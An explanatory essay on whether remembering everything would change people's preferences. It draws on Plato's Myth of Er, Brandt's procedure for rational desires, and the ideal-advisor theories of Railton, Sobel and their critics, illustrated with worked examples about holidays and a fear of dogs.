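# Preferences under perfect recall: whether remembering everything would change what people value

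## What the question asks and what perfect recall could mean

People have forgotten most of the days they lived through, much of what they learned and many opinions they once held, and when they decide what they want, they recall only some of what they still remember. The question of preferences under perfect recall is whether people would want different things if they had forgotten nothing, how different those things would be, and whether those preferences should take priority over their current ones. No established literature goes by this name. The question falls between philosophical theories about what a fully informed person would want and psychological research on memory and choice.

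An early version of the question appears in Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC. In book 10 Socrates tells the story of Er, a soldier who dies in battle, revives and reports what he saw among the dead. Souls return from a thousand years of reward or punishment and choose their next lives from samples, human and animal, that far outnumber them. They drink from the River of Forgetfulness and lose every memory only after they have chosen. Odysseus draws the last lot, so he chooses last. He remembers his former hardships and has given up ambition. After a long search he finds the life of an ordinary citizen "who minded his own business", which the others had ignored. He says he would have taken it even if he had chosen first.

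Odysseus is the case most favorable to memory. Ajax remembers losing the arms of Achilles to a rival, and becomes a lion to avoid being a man again. Agamemnon, who hates humankind for what he suffered, becomes an eagle. The soul with the first lot grabs the greatest tyranny on offer and finds out too late that it includes eating his own children. He had lived decently in a well-ordered city and had come down from heaven, and Plato remarks that souls like his were "unexercised in suffering", whereas most of those who had suffered chose with more care. The effect of memory on a choice seems to depend on what there is to remember. The story is also limited as evidence, because every soul chooses before it drinks and forgets, so nobody can compare Odysseus's choice with the one he would have made in ignorance of his past. Living people are in the opposite position, since they choose after forgetting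 and we don't know what they would choose with all their memories restored.

### Preference, value and memory

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, shown in what the person says or chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and compares one thing with another. A person who finds two options equally good is indifferent between them, while a person who cannot rank them at all has an incomplete preference. A value is a lasting concern, such as honesty or family, that shapes many preferences. People can change a preference without changing any of their values when their beliefs about the options change.

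Episodic memory is memory of particular events as one lived them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Memory* gives the example of one's tenth birthday party and mentions the sense of reliving that comes with it. Semantic memory is memory of facts, including general facts about oneself, without reliving any event. The subject matter does not settle which kind a memory is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), a man remembers that he visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because his parents later told him so. His memory concerns his own past and is still semantic. Perfect recall would give him the visit itself, where he now has only the report. (Where exactly the line runs is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, "delicate and controversial", but cases as clear as this one are enough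 here.)

Retrieval means bringing a stored memory to mind at a given moment. Someone who forgets to buy milk at the shop and remembers on the way home had the memory all along but failed to retrieve it in time. Other experiences never enter memory, and restoring them would give the person new memories of events they had already lived through.

Perfect recall concerns only what a person can bring to mind, so skills fall outside the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* separates declarative memory, of information and events, from procedural memory, which covers abilities such as riding a bicycle. But experience also leaves habits and inclinations that outlast the memory of it. A man may be wary of dogs because of a bite he no longer remembers. Plato's souls, too, chose mostly according to the habits of their former lives. Some of the forgotten past therefore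 already shapes present preferences, which is a reason to expect perfect recall to change them less than one might guess from how much people forget.

### Versions of perfect recall

Perfect recall is an imagined condition in which a person can accurately remember everything they have experienced and learned. (Game theorists use the phrase differently, for a player who never forgets their own earlier moves or what they knew when making them.) The general definition covers several quite different conditions.

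Perfect recall could mean that a person can find any memory by looking for it, or that the person's whole past is in mind at once. The first, recall on demand, is fairly close to what people already have. Psychologists commonly describe long-term memory as having an effectively unlimited capacity, so perfect recall would only stop memories from being lost or becoming inaccessible. Having a whole life in view at every moment would require a different kind of mind, because working memory, the conscious workspace in which people handle ideas, holds only a few items. It is hard to say how much anyone could learn about human preferences from the preferences of such a person. Recall on demand has its own weakness, which is that a person has to know what to look for.

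Kinds of perfect recall could also differ in whether they bring back feelings. A perfect record might resemble a complete diary, where a reader can learn that the writer was frightened on a certain night without feeling frightened. A relived memory would bring the fear back. Even then, the experience may differ from the original, because on some theories of episodic memory the person remembering also understands, while feeling the fear, that the event is in the past.

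The contents can also vary. Perfect recall might cover events only, or it might extend to facts learned and opinions once held.

Accuracy also needs to be defined. It has to mean fidelity to what the person experienced, which is not always what happened. Someone who misheard a remark as an insult would remember hearing an insult. Many psychologists now think of remembering as construction, in which the mind assembles a more or less adequate picture of the past each time. If they are right, a flawless record of a life would be a different faculty rather than an extension of ordinary memory, and people who use it in thought experiments should acknowledge this.

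These distinctions matter because a person's preferences can depend on which kind of perfect recall they have. Suppose Ruth is choosing between a week in a city and a week in a lake house where she and her teenage son spent three earlier holidays, 21 days in all. She remembers a few bright evenings and prefers the lake. If she can recall events on demand, but only the bare events, she looks up the weather, finds that it rained on 13 of the 21 days, and prefers the city. If all the events are in her mind at once, she also notices something she had not thought to look for, that her son only really talked to her on the wet afternoons, and she prefers the lake. If her original feelings return too, she remembers how bored she was on those afternoons and the headaches she had, and she prefers the city again. If she also recalls facts and opinions, she remembers deciding at the end of the third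 summer that those conversations were worth any amount of boredom. She then prefers the lake, as she did at the start, but for entirely different reasons.

A real person's preferences might not shift like this. The example shows only that the question of what Ruth would prefer if she remembered everything has no answer until someone specifies the kind of remembering.

### Restored information and new information

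Perfect recall resembles a more familiar test of what a person would want if fully informed, which some philosophers use to define what is good for someone. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, is based on the preferences a person would have if they knew everything relevant, had thought the matter over calmly and at length, and had reasoned without mistakes. Perfect recall is a much weaker condition because it only restores what the person has forgotten. It doesn't add facts they never learned or make them calmer or better at reasoning.

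Suppose Ruth is about to book a house by a lake, and a quarry opened nearby last winter. If she read about the quarry in a newspaper and forgot, perfect recall would let her remember it before she books. If she never heard of it, she could remember every minute of her life and still book the house. Perfect recall restores only what a person has already experienced or learned, so people with narrow or sheltered histories stand to gain least from it. This was roughly the problem for the soul in Plato's Myth of Er who chose a tyrant's life.

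The distinction between perfect recall and full information is less clear when restored memories lead to new beliefs. Ruth may have learned years ago that the house has lead pipes, forgotten it, and much later learned that lead harms the developing brain. Remembering both facts, she draws a conclusion she never held before. It seems reasonable to allow this under perfect recall, since she has received no information from outside. Recall also brings back errors. A mistaken belief returns as she held it, with its correction only if she ever came across one, whereas full information would correct the mistake.

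Remembering something can undermine a preference even when the memory contains no information about the options. The same encyclopedia entry recounts an example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. A car salesman makes himself like the useless extras that his brand offers so that he can sell better. He loses his job, and the dealer offers him a car with all of those extras. He remembers how he came to like them and chooses not to act on the liking. Millgram uses the example to discuss whether a desire produced at will can be genuine, and he thinks such a desire could work if the person forgot its origin. Some present preferences may survive only because people have forgotten how they acquired them.

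### Whether, how much, and with what authority

The question has three parts: whether perfect recall would change people's preferences, by how much, and which preferences have authority, the ones people have now or the ones they would have if they remembered everything.

Preferences can shift because a person's beliefs change or because their values do. A model by the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey describes the first case precisely. An option's worth is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. When the person accepts a new proposition, the probabilities change but the worth of each complete outcome stays fixed. Suppose Ruth gives a dry day at the lake 10 points, a wet day there 2, and any day in the city 6. Going by the bright evenings, she puts the chance of a dry day at 0.7, which makes a lake day worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 =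 7.6, more than the city. When she recalls the 13 wet days and takes them as her guide, the chance of a dry day falls to 8/21, about 0.38, and a lake day is worth only about 5.0. She now prefers the city, although she likes sunshine as much as before.

Reliving the wet afternoons could change the 2 itself, which the model does not allow. Only that kind of change would affect what Ruth cares about. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much apparent change of taste, including addiction and fashion, comes from changes in information, or more precisely in prices and incomes, while underlying preferences stay stable. If that held for memory, perfect recall would change people's choices but not their values. The encyclopedia entry expresses doubt that belief-based models can represent every change of preference, and a relived feeling looks like a good candidate for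 an exception.

A simple measure of the size of a shift is the share of option pairs that a person ranks differently before and after. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four options give six pairs. Suppose Ruth also considers a walking tour and staying at home. Before recall she ranks the lake first, then the city, the walking tour and home. After looking up the weather, which counts against both outdoor holidays, she ranks the city first, then home, the lake and the walking tour.

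| Pair | Preferred before | Preferred after | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake or city | Lake | City | Yes |
| Lake or walking tour | Lake | Lake | No |
| Lake or home | Lake | Home | Yes |
| City or walking tour | City | City | No |
| City or home | City | City | No |
| Walking tour or home | Walking tour | Home | Yes |

Three of the six pairs differ, so the divergence is 3/6, or one half. A divergence of 0 would mean the ranking was unchanged, and 1 would mean it was completely reversed. Statisticians call the number of differing pairs the Kendall tau distance.

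When someone's preference between two items changes, their preferences between other pairs usually change too. If someone ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C and comes to prefer C to A, at least one other pair must change to keep the ranking consistent, since B cannot stay both below A and above C. One recovered memory can therefore produce a divergence of two thirds or more on a short list. A pair that Ruth could not rank before and can rank now also counts as different, but it should be counted separately, because she had no earlier ranking of that pair to overturn and memory may only have filled the gap.

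The measure is crude in other ways. It gives trivial and grave pairs the same weight, and the result depends on which options someone puts on the list. Swapping Ruth's top two options changes one pair in six, as does swapping her bottom two, but only the first swap changes which holiday she books. The measure also leaves out reasons, so it shows no change between Ruth's first preference for the lake and her last, even though her reasons changed.

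A large divergence would not by itself give the remembering person's preferences authority. Followers of David Hume hold that a preference is open to rational criticism only if it is inconsistent with others or rests on a false belief. On their view, the 13 wet days should influence Ruth's preference because they correct her estimate of the weather. Ajax's grievance involves no mistake of fact, so a Humean cannot say that remembering it made his choice better or worse. Other philosophers allow criticism through second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. If Ajax wished he were less bitter, he would have grounds for discounting the choice his memory drove him to. If that is right, surviving or arising under perfect recall is not enough to give a preference authority. The remembering person must also be willing to stand by it. The same demand could be made of present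 preferences, which economists and survey researchers often take as given.

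## Brandt's test: calling to mind vividly everything one knows

Some moral philosophers have long held that a person's good depends on corrected preferences rather than present ones. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). In a passage that Teresa Robertson quotes, he identified a person's overall future good with whatever that person would want and pursue now, all things considered, after correctly foreseeing where every available course of action would lead and fully imagining the results. The philosopher David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points to another passage, where Sidgwick requires "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having the thing would be like. Someone who knows every fact about a career but cannot imagine how its days would feel does not meet this condition.

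Although Sidgwick's person looks forward and the person with perfect recall looks back, people make forecasts largely from memories, as Ruth does when she judges next summer at the lake by three earlier ones. Perfect recall would give her better material for a forecast, but only of options that resemble something in her past.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt made Sidgwick's idea more like a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sidgwick had required perfect information, but Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt required only knowledge of established facts. If we restrict that knowledge further, to what the person has experienced or learned, Brandt's procedure tests preferences under perfect recall.

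### How the test works

Brandt wanted to know whether people can criticize a desire in the way they criticize a belief. He thought they could if exposure to facts and logic would change the desire. The procedure he proposed is confusingly called "cognitive psychotherapy". It is a philosophical procedure that draws on several kinds of treatment, and no clinic offers it. Sennett explains and disputes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*.

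The procedure applies to intrinsic desires and aversions, meaning wants and dislikes that remain when a person ignores consequences. A man who wants a promotion only for the salary has no intrinsic desire for it, and he will lose interest if he learns that the salary stays the same. Brandt made the bolder claim that information can also change what people want for its own sake.

The person calls the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A smoker, for example, would have to picture lung disease many times, when he is reaching for a cigarette. It is not enough that he once read about the disease and now accepts in a general way that smoking is harmful. Brandt also lists influences that the procedure must exclude: the prestige of another person, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation.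 Each could bring somebody's values into a process that Brandt wanted to use only facts and logic.

Brandt classes every desire as either rational, if it survives the procedure or is produced by it, or irrational, if it disappears. He uses "rational" in a weak sense, since he adds that a person need not be irrational for lacking a rational desire. He still proposed that "rationally desired" could replace "good" in moral discussion without the loss of any point worth making.

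On Brandt's view, facts should be able to dislodge a desire because people acquire desires by conditioning and can lose them the same way. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper describes three ways of unlearning that Brandt relied on. In counterconditioning, an unpleasant association replaces a pleasant one. In inhibition, the thing keeps appearing without its old accompaniment until the response dies away. In discrimination, which Piper considers the most important for Brandt's argument, the person notices how the thing differs from similar things that first produced the response.

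Brandt used this theory to sort mistaken desires into classes, and full memory would help with some much more than others. Some desires rest on false beliefs. In Piper's example, someone wants to become a stockbroker to satisfy his parents' wish for his financial security, then discovers that they care more about his happiness. Remembering could correct his mistake only if they had once told him so. Other desires come from advertising or cultural bias, as when a person dislikes a low-prestige job that would in practice be satisfying. With perfect recall, this person might realize that the dislike came from other people's remarks rather than from experience of the work, but would still lack that experience.

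Desires can also come from generalizing from untypical examples. Memory can help most with these, because the person may have already encountered all the typical examples. The last class is desires caused by severe early deprivation, such as a drive for wealth in someone who grew up poor. Piper doubts that reflecting on the origin of such a desire would remove it. A rich man who remembers his poor childhood more vividly may congratulate himself and want money even more.

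### The man who was afraid of dogs

Suppose a dog bit Tom when he was six. He is now forty and has met dogs 411 other times without being harmed. He remembers the bite and seven of the other meetings, so a bite occurred in one in eight of the meetings he remembers, but in only one in 412 of all his meetings with dogs.

The better estimate will not cure Tom, because he dislikes being near dogs even when he is sure they are harmless. His aversion is intrinsic, so Brandt's procedure has to work on the aversion itself. When a neighbor's dog approaches, Tom recalls one quiet meeting after another, so he repeatedly thinks of dogs without pain. He also recalls the bite in detail. The dog was chained and eating when he grabbed its bowl. The neighbor's dog is loose and has no food to guard. Brandt would predict that Tom's general fear fades. Tom might still have an aversion to taking food from chained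 dogs, which would count as rational.

Recall could also have the opposite effect. Tom now knows that the bite hurt, but under perfect recall he might feel the teeth again and hear his mother scream. The 411 other memories are mostly dull and may not outweigh the bite, despite their number.

Another problem is that Tom may not have been calm during the harmless meetings. Suppose he was frightened on 300 of those 411 occasions, when he crossed the road or hid behind his father. If he recalls only the events, he remembers one injury in 412 meetings, but if he also recalls his feelings, he remembers being frightened in 301 of them, and each memory pairs a dog with fear again. Brandt might answer that Tom should vividly imagine only the facts about the dogs and leave out his old reactions, but a memory that Tom relives will contain both.

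The evidence on repeated recall does not clearly favor either outcome. Therapists treat phobias by having patients repeatedly face what they fear in a safe setting, and the fear often declines, much as Brandt would expect. But Sennett points out that several of the treatments behind Brandt's proposal combine information with relaxation or hypnosis. Their success therefore doesn't show how much the information would have achieved alone.

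Colombo, Serino and colleagues (2021), in *The Moderating Role of Emotion Regulation*, followed 71 Spanish university students who each recorded a bad event within twelve hours of it. Most of the events were quarrels with friends, relatives or partners. The students rated how much they were ruminating (continually going over their feelings and reactions) and how much they were trying to see the situation differently, which psychologists call reappraisal. A week later and again a month later, the researchers asked them unannounced questions about the memory.

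Students who had ruminated more were more emotionally involved with the memory on both occasions. Among moderate and heavy ruminators, even mild events still evoked strong emotion. After a month, students who had reappraised little tended to rate intense events as worse than they had on the day, while those who had reappraised a great deal tended to rate them as less bad.

This is weak evidence about causes. The researchers measured each habit with a single question, ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and did not assign anyone to ruminate. Rumination also differs from perfect recall, because heavy ruminators reported fewer sensory details the more intense the event had been. Still, the study does not support the idea that going over an event many times is enough to wear out its emotional force.

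A 1997 experiment shows that recall can weaken a reaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery*, Andrade, Kavanagh and Baddeley found that deliberately moving the eyes while holding an image in mind makes the image less vivid and less emotional afterwards. Brandt could not use this method, because he requires the greatest possible vividness and moving one's eyes adds no information. Reappraisal fits his rules better, at least when it consists of facts. Tom may remind himself that the dog was guarding its food, but if he tells himself that the bite made him a stronger person, he has probably broken the rule against evaluative language.

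### When the desire survives

Suppose Tom completes the whole procedure and is still afraid. Brandt acknowledged that some desires are learned so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish them, and said that his definition counts them as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. By the same definition, a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger has a rational desire to eat, and an alcoholic who has already lost his family and his job because of his desire to drink has a rational desire to drink.

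Sennett suggests calling a desire irrational if the procedure alters it, rational if the procedure could create or strengthen it, and non-rational if the procedure has no effect. This sensibly classes Tom's fear as non-rational if recall leaves it unchanged. But if reliving the bite makes the fear worse, the scheme implausibly counts it as rational.

Brandt's partial defense is that he was proposing a new use for the word "rational", in which calling Tom's fear rational means only that facts and logic cannot remove it. But Tom would then have little reason to be guided by the verdict. Norman Daniels, whose criticism Sennett reports, would rather use stronger techniques on clearly mistaken desires. Someone would first have to identify those desires, which is what Brandt designed his procedure to do.

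In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, J. David Velleman (1988) objected that the result depends on how the person represents the facts. Tom can represent his history as the fraction 1/412. He can replay every meeting, which at two minutes each would take nearly fourteen hours and include only a few seconds of biting. He can also picture the bite next to one typical quiet meeting, which makes the two look equally important. All three representations are accurate, but they could easily affect him differently. According to *What is Mental Imagery?*, a review of imagery in mental disorders, images can imitate real experience and so powerfully affect both emotion and motivation, which means that a picture and a sentence with the same content can have different effects.

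Requiring ideal vividness does not determine which of these representations Tom should use, since he could make any of them more vivid. If he tried them all, they might change his preferences in different ways, and the order in which he took them might then decide the result. Perfect recall handles this problem somewhat better than full information does, because a relived memory already has a form, the one in which the person lived the event. Frequencies have no such form, because nobody ever experienced one bite in 412 meetings as a single event.

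Allan Gibbard objected in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vivid awareness of the facts can produce aversions that nobody thinks rational. Perfect recall would make such cases common. For example, a doctor with perfect recall who dissected a human hand as a student might picture the fat and tendons whenever somebody offered her a hand, and no longer want to shake it. She would have made no error of fact or logic. Brandt could not dismiss the memory as irrelevant, because he counts information as relevant when awareness of it would change what the person wants.

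We could repair the test by admitting only information about what the option would be like. A doctor learns very little about how a handshake feels from knowing the anatomy of a hand. Sobel notes that some philosophers with similar theories already require less than full information. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination.

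Even this repair leaves a problem, because shaking hands really would be unpleasant for the doctor who remembers everything, but fine for the actual doctor, who has forgotten the dissection. So the forecast must describe the option as the forgetful person would experience it. Peter Railton, quoted in Loeb (1995), allows for this difference by asking what a fully informed person would want her actual self to want.

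### The agent who undergoes the therapy

Rosati (2000), in *Brandt's Notion of Therapeutic Agency*, focused on the agent who goes through the procedure. As Brandt describes it, she does surprisingly little. She calls facts to mind, and conditioning removes some of her desires. Her approval or disapproval of the result doesn't affect which desires count as rational.

Piper makes a related complaint in her chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. She thinks Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation, and that his procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones when he needed to separate rational from irrational. She also says the test can be read in two ways: a desire might count as rational because it survives, whatever the reason, or it might survive because the person, now well informed, recognizes it as rational. Tom's stubborn fear passes on the first reading but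 may fail on the second, since Tom could judge it absurd and still feel it.

In a 1996 paper, by Sobel's account, Rosati had already proposed that corrected desires have authority only if the person, when sober and aware, accepts the conditions of correction as authoritative. Tom might accept the judgment of a version of himself who has calmly surveyed all 412 meetings, and reject that of a version who has just relived the bite. Brandt would have reason to resist, because Tom's opinion about which conditions to trust could come from his upbringing. But if Tom's opinion has no role, it is hard to say why he should defer to the result of the procedure. Drugs and behavioral conditioning also change desires, as Sennett observes, so information does not have special standing just because it can change them.

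### Why correct desires at all?

David Enoch generalized this problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005). His targets include subjectivists about well-being, who hold that a person's desiring something in the right way makes it good for her, rather than detecting a goodness that was already there. Enoch asked why they should correct the desire before counting it.

Enoch compared correcting desires to repairing a wristwatch. People who want to know the time have good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows and a watch in good order tracks it better. If the watch determined the time, however, it would be ten past four whenever the watch showed ten past four. A weak battery could not make it wrong, and the usual reason for repairing it would be gone. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in this position, because when they correct desires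 they act as if there were an independent fact about value for the desires to track, which they deny.

They cannot easily give up the correction, however. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible. A theory that counted her uncorrected desire would imply that the marriage is good for her. Enoch accepts that corrected desires give more plausible verdicts, but replies that philosophers could construct many theories to fit the same verdicts and that a theory needs a further rationale.

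Enoch also considers an appeal to ordinary practice, in which people try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. He thinks they do this because they already believe, rightly or wrongly, that value is independent of them. He makes one exception to his criticism, for philosophers who say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer a replacement. Sobel places Brandt among these philosophers, so Brandt is less vulnerable to the objection than he first appears.

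Sobel's own reply begins with a test of which ice cream a person likes best. A careful experimenter would have the taster clean their palate between flavors, keep their hunger constant and vary the order. The experimenter needs no opinion about which flavor the taster ought to prefer, and could take all these precautions without seeing the results. The independent fact that the precautions help to track is what each flavor is like. Subjectivists can correct desires for the same reason. A desire that depends on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person imagines it. Someone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good therefore has reason to make sure that the person wants the actual thing.

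Enoch also argued that subjectivists should favor actual desires because only these desires connect a person's good with the person as they are. Sobel finds this unconvincing. People who would love butter pecan ice cream if they tried it have no reason to feel that it is alien to them, and visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat. Counting every actual desire would also mean counting desires that people disown.

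Sobel seems right that a subjectivist can want accurate information without secretly believing in independent values. But the ice cream case favors his view, and he admits that subjectivism is more contentious outside matters of taste. He also admits that the woman does, in an ordinary sense, desire to marry her sweetheart. A subjectivist could agree with him about accuracy and still give her actual desire some weight.

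If corrected desires get their authority from accuracy about the options, then perfect recall has authority only when it improves that accuracy. Tom can learn what dogs are usually like from the 411 harmless meetings, so he has a reason to trust the preference he would form after recalling them. But if reliving the bite makes him expect the neighbor's dog to bite him too, it distorts his forecast, and he has no more reason to trust a preference based on that forecast than the one he has now.

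Sobel's argument explains less when a memory concerns the origin of a desire. Millgram's salesman knows exactly what the useless extras on the car are like, but he distrusts his liking for them because he remembers how he acquired it. His picture of the car was never wrong, so the value of an accurate forecast cannot explain why that memory might matter, whereas Rosati's proposal can if the salesman does not accept a liking that he cultivated for the sake of sales.

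Sobel also leaves open whether anyone could have an accurate forecast of every life they might lead. He, Velleman, Loeb and Rosati (1995) had all doubted this in earlier work, and he accepts that the doubt, if justified, damages any theory that makes a person's good depend on such a forecast.

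## Sobel's advisor who remembers many lives

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) sets out an early, detailed version of his doubt that anyone could forecast every life they might lead. It concerns theories like Brandt's and a later one by the philosopher Peter Railton, who asked what a better-informed version of a person would advise that person to do. Sobel worked out what such an advisor would have to go through before giving advice. The last step is to recall many lives perfectly, instead of just one.

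### Railton's advisor

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an actual person, A, whose desires often come from ignorance or confusion, "as hindsight attests". He then imagines A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, flawless reasoning about means and ends, and full knowledge of his body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history. Roughly, something is good for A if A+ would want himself to want it, supposing he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, named theories of this kind ideal advisor theories.

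A+ has "complete and vivid knowledge" of himself, including his history, so he knows everything A would know with perfect recall, and much more. In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

Railton asks what A+ would want for A, rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. A summary of the debate by crazy88 and a co-author, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to go to the movies. It would help her to look up the showtimes, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. Similarly, a woman who remembers everything doesn't need a diary, though she might well want her forgetful self to keep one.

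Railton admits that A+ may be unable to put his own desires entirely aside when he thinks about A. He treats this as a measurement problem. Giving a person all this information may disturb the psychology that the theory is meant to measure, just as asking people about their preferences tends to affect the preferences they express.

On Railton's theory, however, facts about A, not the advisor's wishes, make things good for A. Facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make clear liquids good for him, and also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. This seems to give Railton an answer to Enoch, since a corrected desire has something independent to track. If he is right, the preferences of someone with perfect recall would be evidence about what is good for her, but they could mislead where remembering had disturbed her judgment.

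### Living every life and forgetting it

According to crazy88, Sobel makes two claims about how A+ could learn what each of A's possible lives would be like. The first is that nobody can judge certain lives without having lived them, and the second is that living one life can leave a person unable to live another without bias.

Rosati opens her paper with people who must choose between a secular life and a religious one, or between the arts and business. A description of a monastery's timetable would tell an advisor very little about how the day feels to a believer. If she lived as a believer and then as someone raised without religion, she would bring memories to the second life that such a person does not have. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates the difficulty with the assassination of President Kennedy. The news comes as a shock in every life that includes it, but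 an advisor who remembered her earlier lives would be shocked only the first time.

Sobel therefore uses an amnesia model, in which the advisor lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next, and so on. After the last life the amnesia ends and she remembers them all. Campbell compares each life to a dream that seems real while it lasts and that the sleeper vividly recalls on waking, along with all the earlier dreams.

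Someone who faces only 20 yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible lives. If each lasted 60 years, the advisor would have to remember nearly 63 million years.

In a 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa rejected the claim that an advisor must live a life to judge it. He thought she could assess it from the facts, without taking up its point of view, and he found it hard to see how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important way. He is plainly right about Lonnie, since a doctor who has never been dehydrated could give the same advice, but he is less convincing about the monastery, because much of the person's decision depends on what daily life there feels like.

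### What the returning memories would do

Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life may be very different from living it. When the memories return, the advisor's outlook depends on all the lives she remembers. She no longer shares the outlook of the people who lived them, and she may be unable to judge any one life properly.

An example that Campbell uses for another purpose shows how an advisor's recall could go wrong. Jackie thinks her marriage is a great success and does not know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in exactly this position and calls the woman's life pitiable. When she discovers the truth about her own life, she may judge it less harshly, because she also has friendships and projects that she had undervalued. An advisor who recalls Jackie's happy years is in much the same position as Jackie watching the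 film. The advisor knows about the affair, so Jackie's contentment looks foolish to her, though it never did to Jackie at the time.

Campbell's solution is to ask the advisor a narrower question than which life she prefers. She recalls how satisfying each moment felt at the time, whatever she thought of it later, and compares whole lives two at a time. A life gets two points for a win, one if she cannot tell the two apart, and none for a loss. Suppose she cannot tell life X from life Y, or Y from life Z, but is sure that X was more satisfying than Z. X then scores three, Y two and Z one, so the points rank all three lives even though she could decide only one of the three comparisons. Campbell thinks this would be more reliable than ranking flavors of ice cream, which people trust themselves to do even without the precautions in Sobel's tasting test.

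However, the ranking covers only how the lives feel. Campbell accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that the advisor would probably not want it for her actual self. His reply to the claim that nobody could compare the experiences is plausible, but it depends on setting aside what the advisor would prefer.

Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the advisor mad. A defender of the theory could stipulate that she stays sane. But perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her would go mad, in which case no suitable advisor exists. This is a guess, because nobody knows how 63 million years of memories would affect a mind. But the theory still faces a dilemma, because every improvement that helps the advisor stay sane also makes her less like the person she is supposed to advise.

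A sane advisor might still give terrible advice. Having known far better lives, she might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and decide that the person would be better off dead. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes better for someone, but he objects that the advisor would be reacting to the gap between her own condition and the actual person's, when she should be judging how good the actual person's life is.

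*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a variant in which a man's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was before. His advisor shares this desire, and for the advisor, becoming the actual man again would be a catastrophic decline. So the advisor would want to die if he were to become the man again, although the man himself has not declined at all. The post credits the philosopher Liz Harman with two remedies. One is to treat the desire as referring to the actual man's abilities. The other is to ask the advisor what he wants on the hypothesis that he is in the man's condition and always has been. Either remedy would deal with this sort of desire, but it isn't obvious that either would help with an advisor who just finds ordinary life miserable by comparison.

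### Advisors who disagree

People's outlooks change as they age, so a person could have one advisor at 20 and another at 50. Sobel points out that the two might disagree. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and a philosopher who claims that all the advisors would agree has to argue for it.

crazy88 and the co-author suggest letting them vote. On their proposal, someone simulates many versions of a person, starting from different ages and following different paths, and these versions vote on choices and make trades with one another. Each version lives only one life, so nobody needs amnesia. The proposal belongs to a plan for AI systems that would act on people's extrapolated wishes, and its purpose is to find out roughly what someone values. It can therefore tolerate mistakes that would ruin a definition like Railton's.

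Suppose Nora was devout until she lost her faith at 31, and is now 50 and secular. A religious community where she spent two years in her twenties has invited her back for a year, but she would rather keep her job. If each Nora from age 18 to 50 has one vote, the 13 devout Noras vote to go and lose to the 20 secular ones, who vote to stay. If the invitation had come when she was 40, there would have been only ten secular Noras and the devout ones would have won, although no Nora would have changed her vote.

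Trading might be fairer. If the devout Noras care more about the matter, they could give up the year in return for a month at Easter. But to say that they care more, we need a way to compare the strength of a wish at 20 with the strength of a wish at 50, and crazy88 and the co-author acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this. They also acknowledge that no member of this parliament would have lived all the lives, so each could misjudge the ones she had not lived. If most of the possible versions were insane, members chosen at random would mostly be insane.

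The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees an earlier problem in choosing a procedure for turning a person into an advisor. Different procedures, or the same experiences in a different order, could produce advisors with very different values. On the theories he discusses, there is no independent truth about value to show which advisor went wrong. He imagines a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too could regard reading it as brainwashing or as insight, but after reading it she would call it insight.

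Railton hoped to reach A+ through a long series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire. He had already admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves which imagined versions of themselves to trust. This is close to Rosati's view that corrected desires have authority only if the person accepts the conditions under which they were corrected.

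### A judge with no standpoint of her own

Rosati has another objection, which would apply even if there were only one advisor and one procedure. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating licorice ice cream does not give someone new tastes, but the first of these lives develops a sensitivity that the second stifles, and a normal person has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either one fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin adds that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

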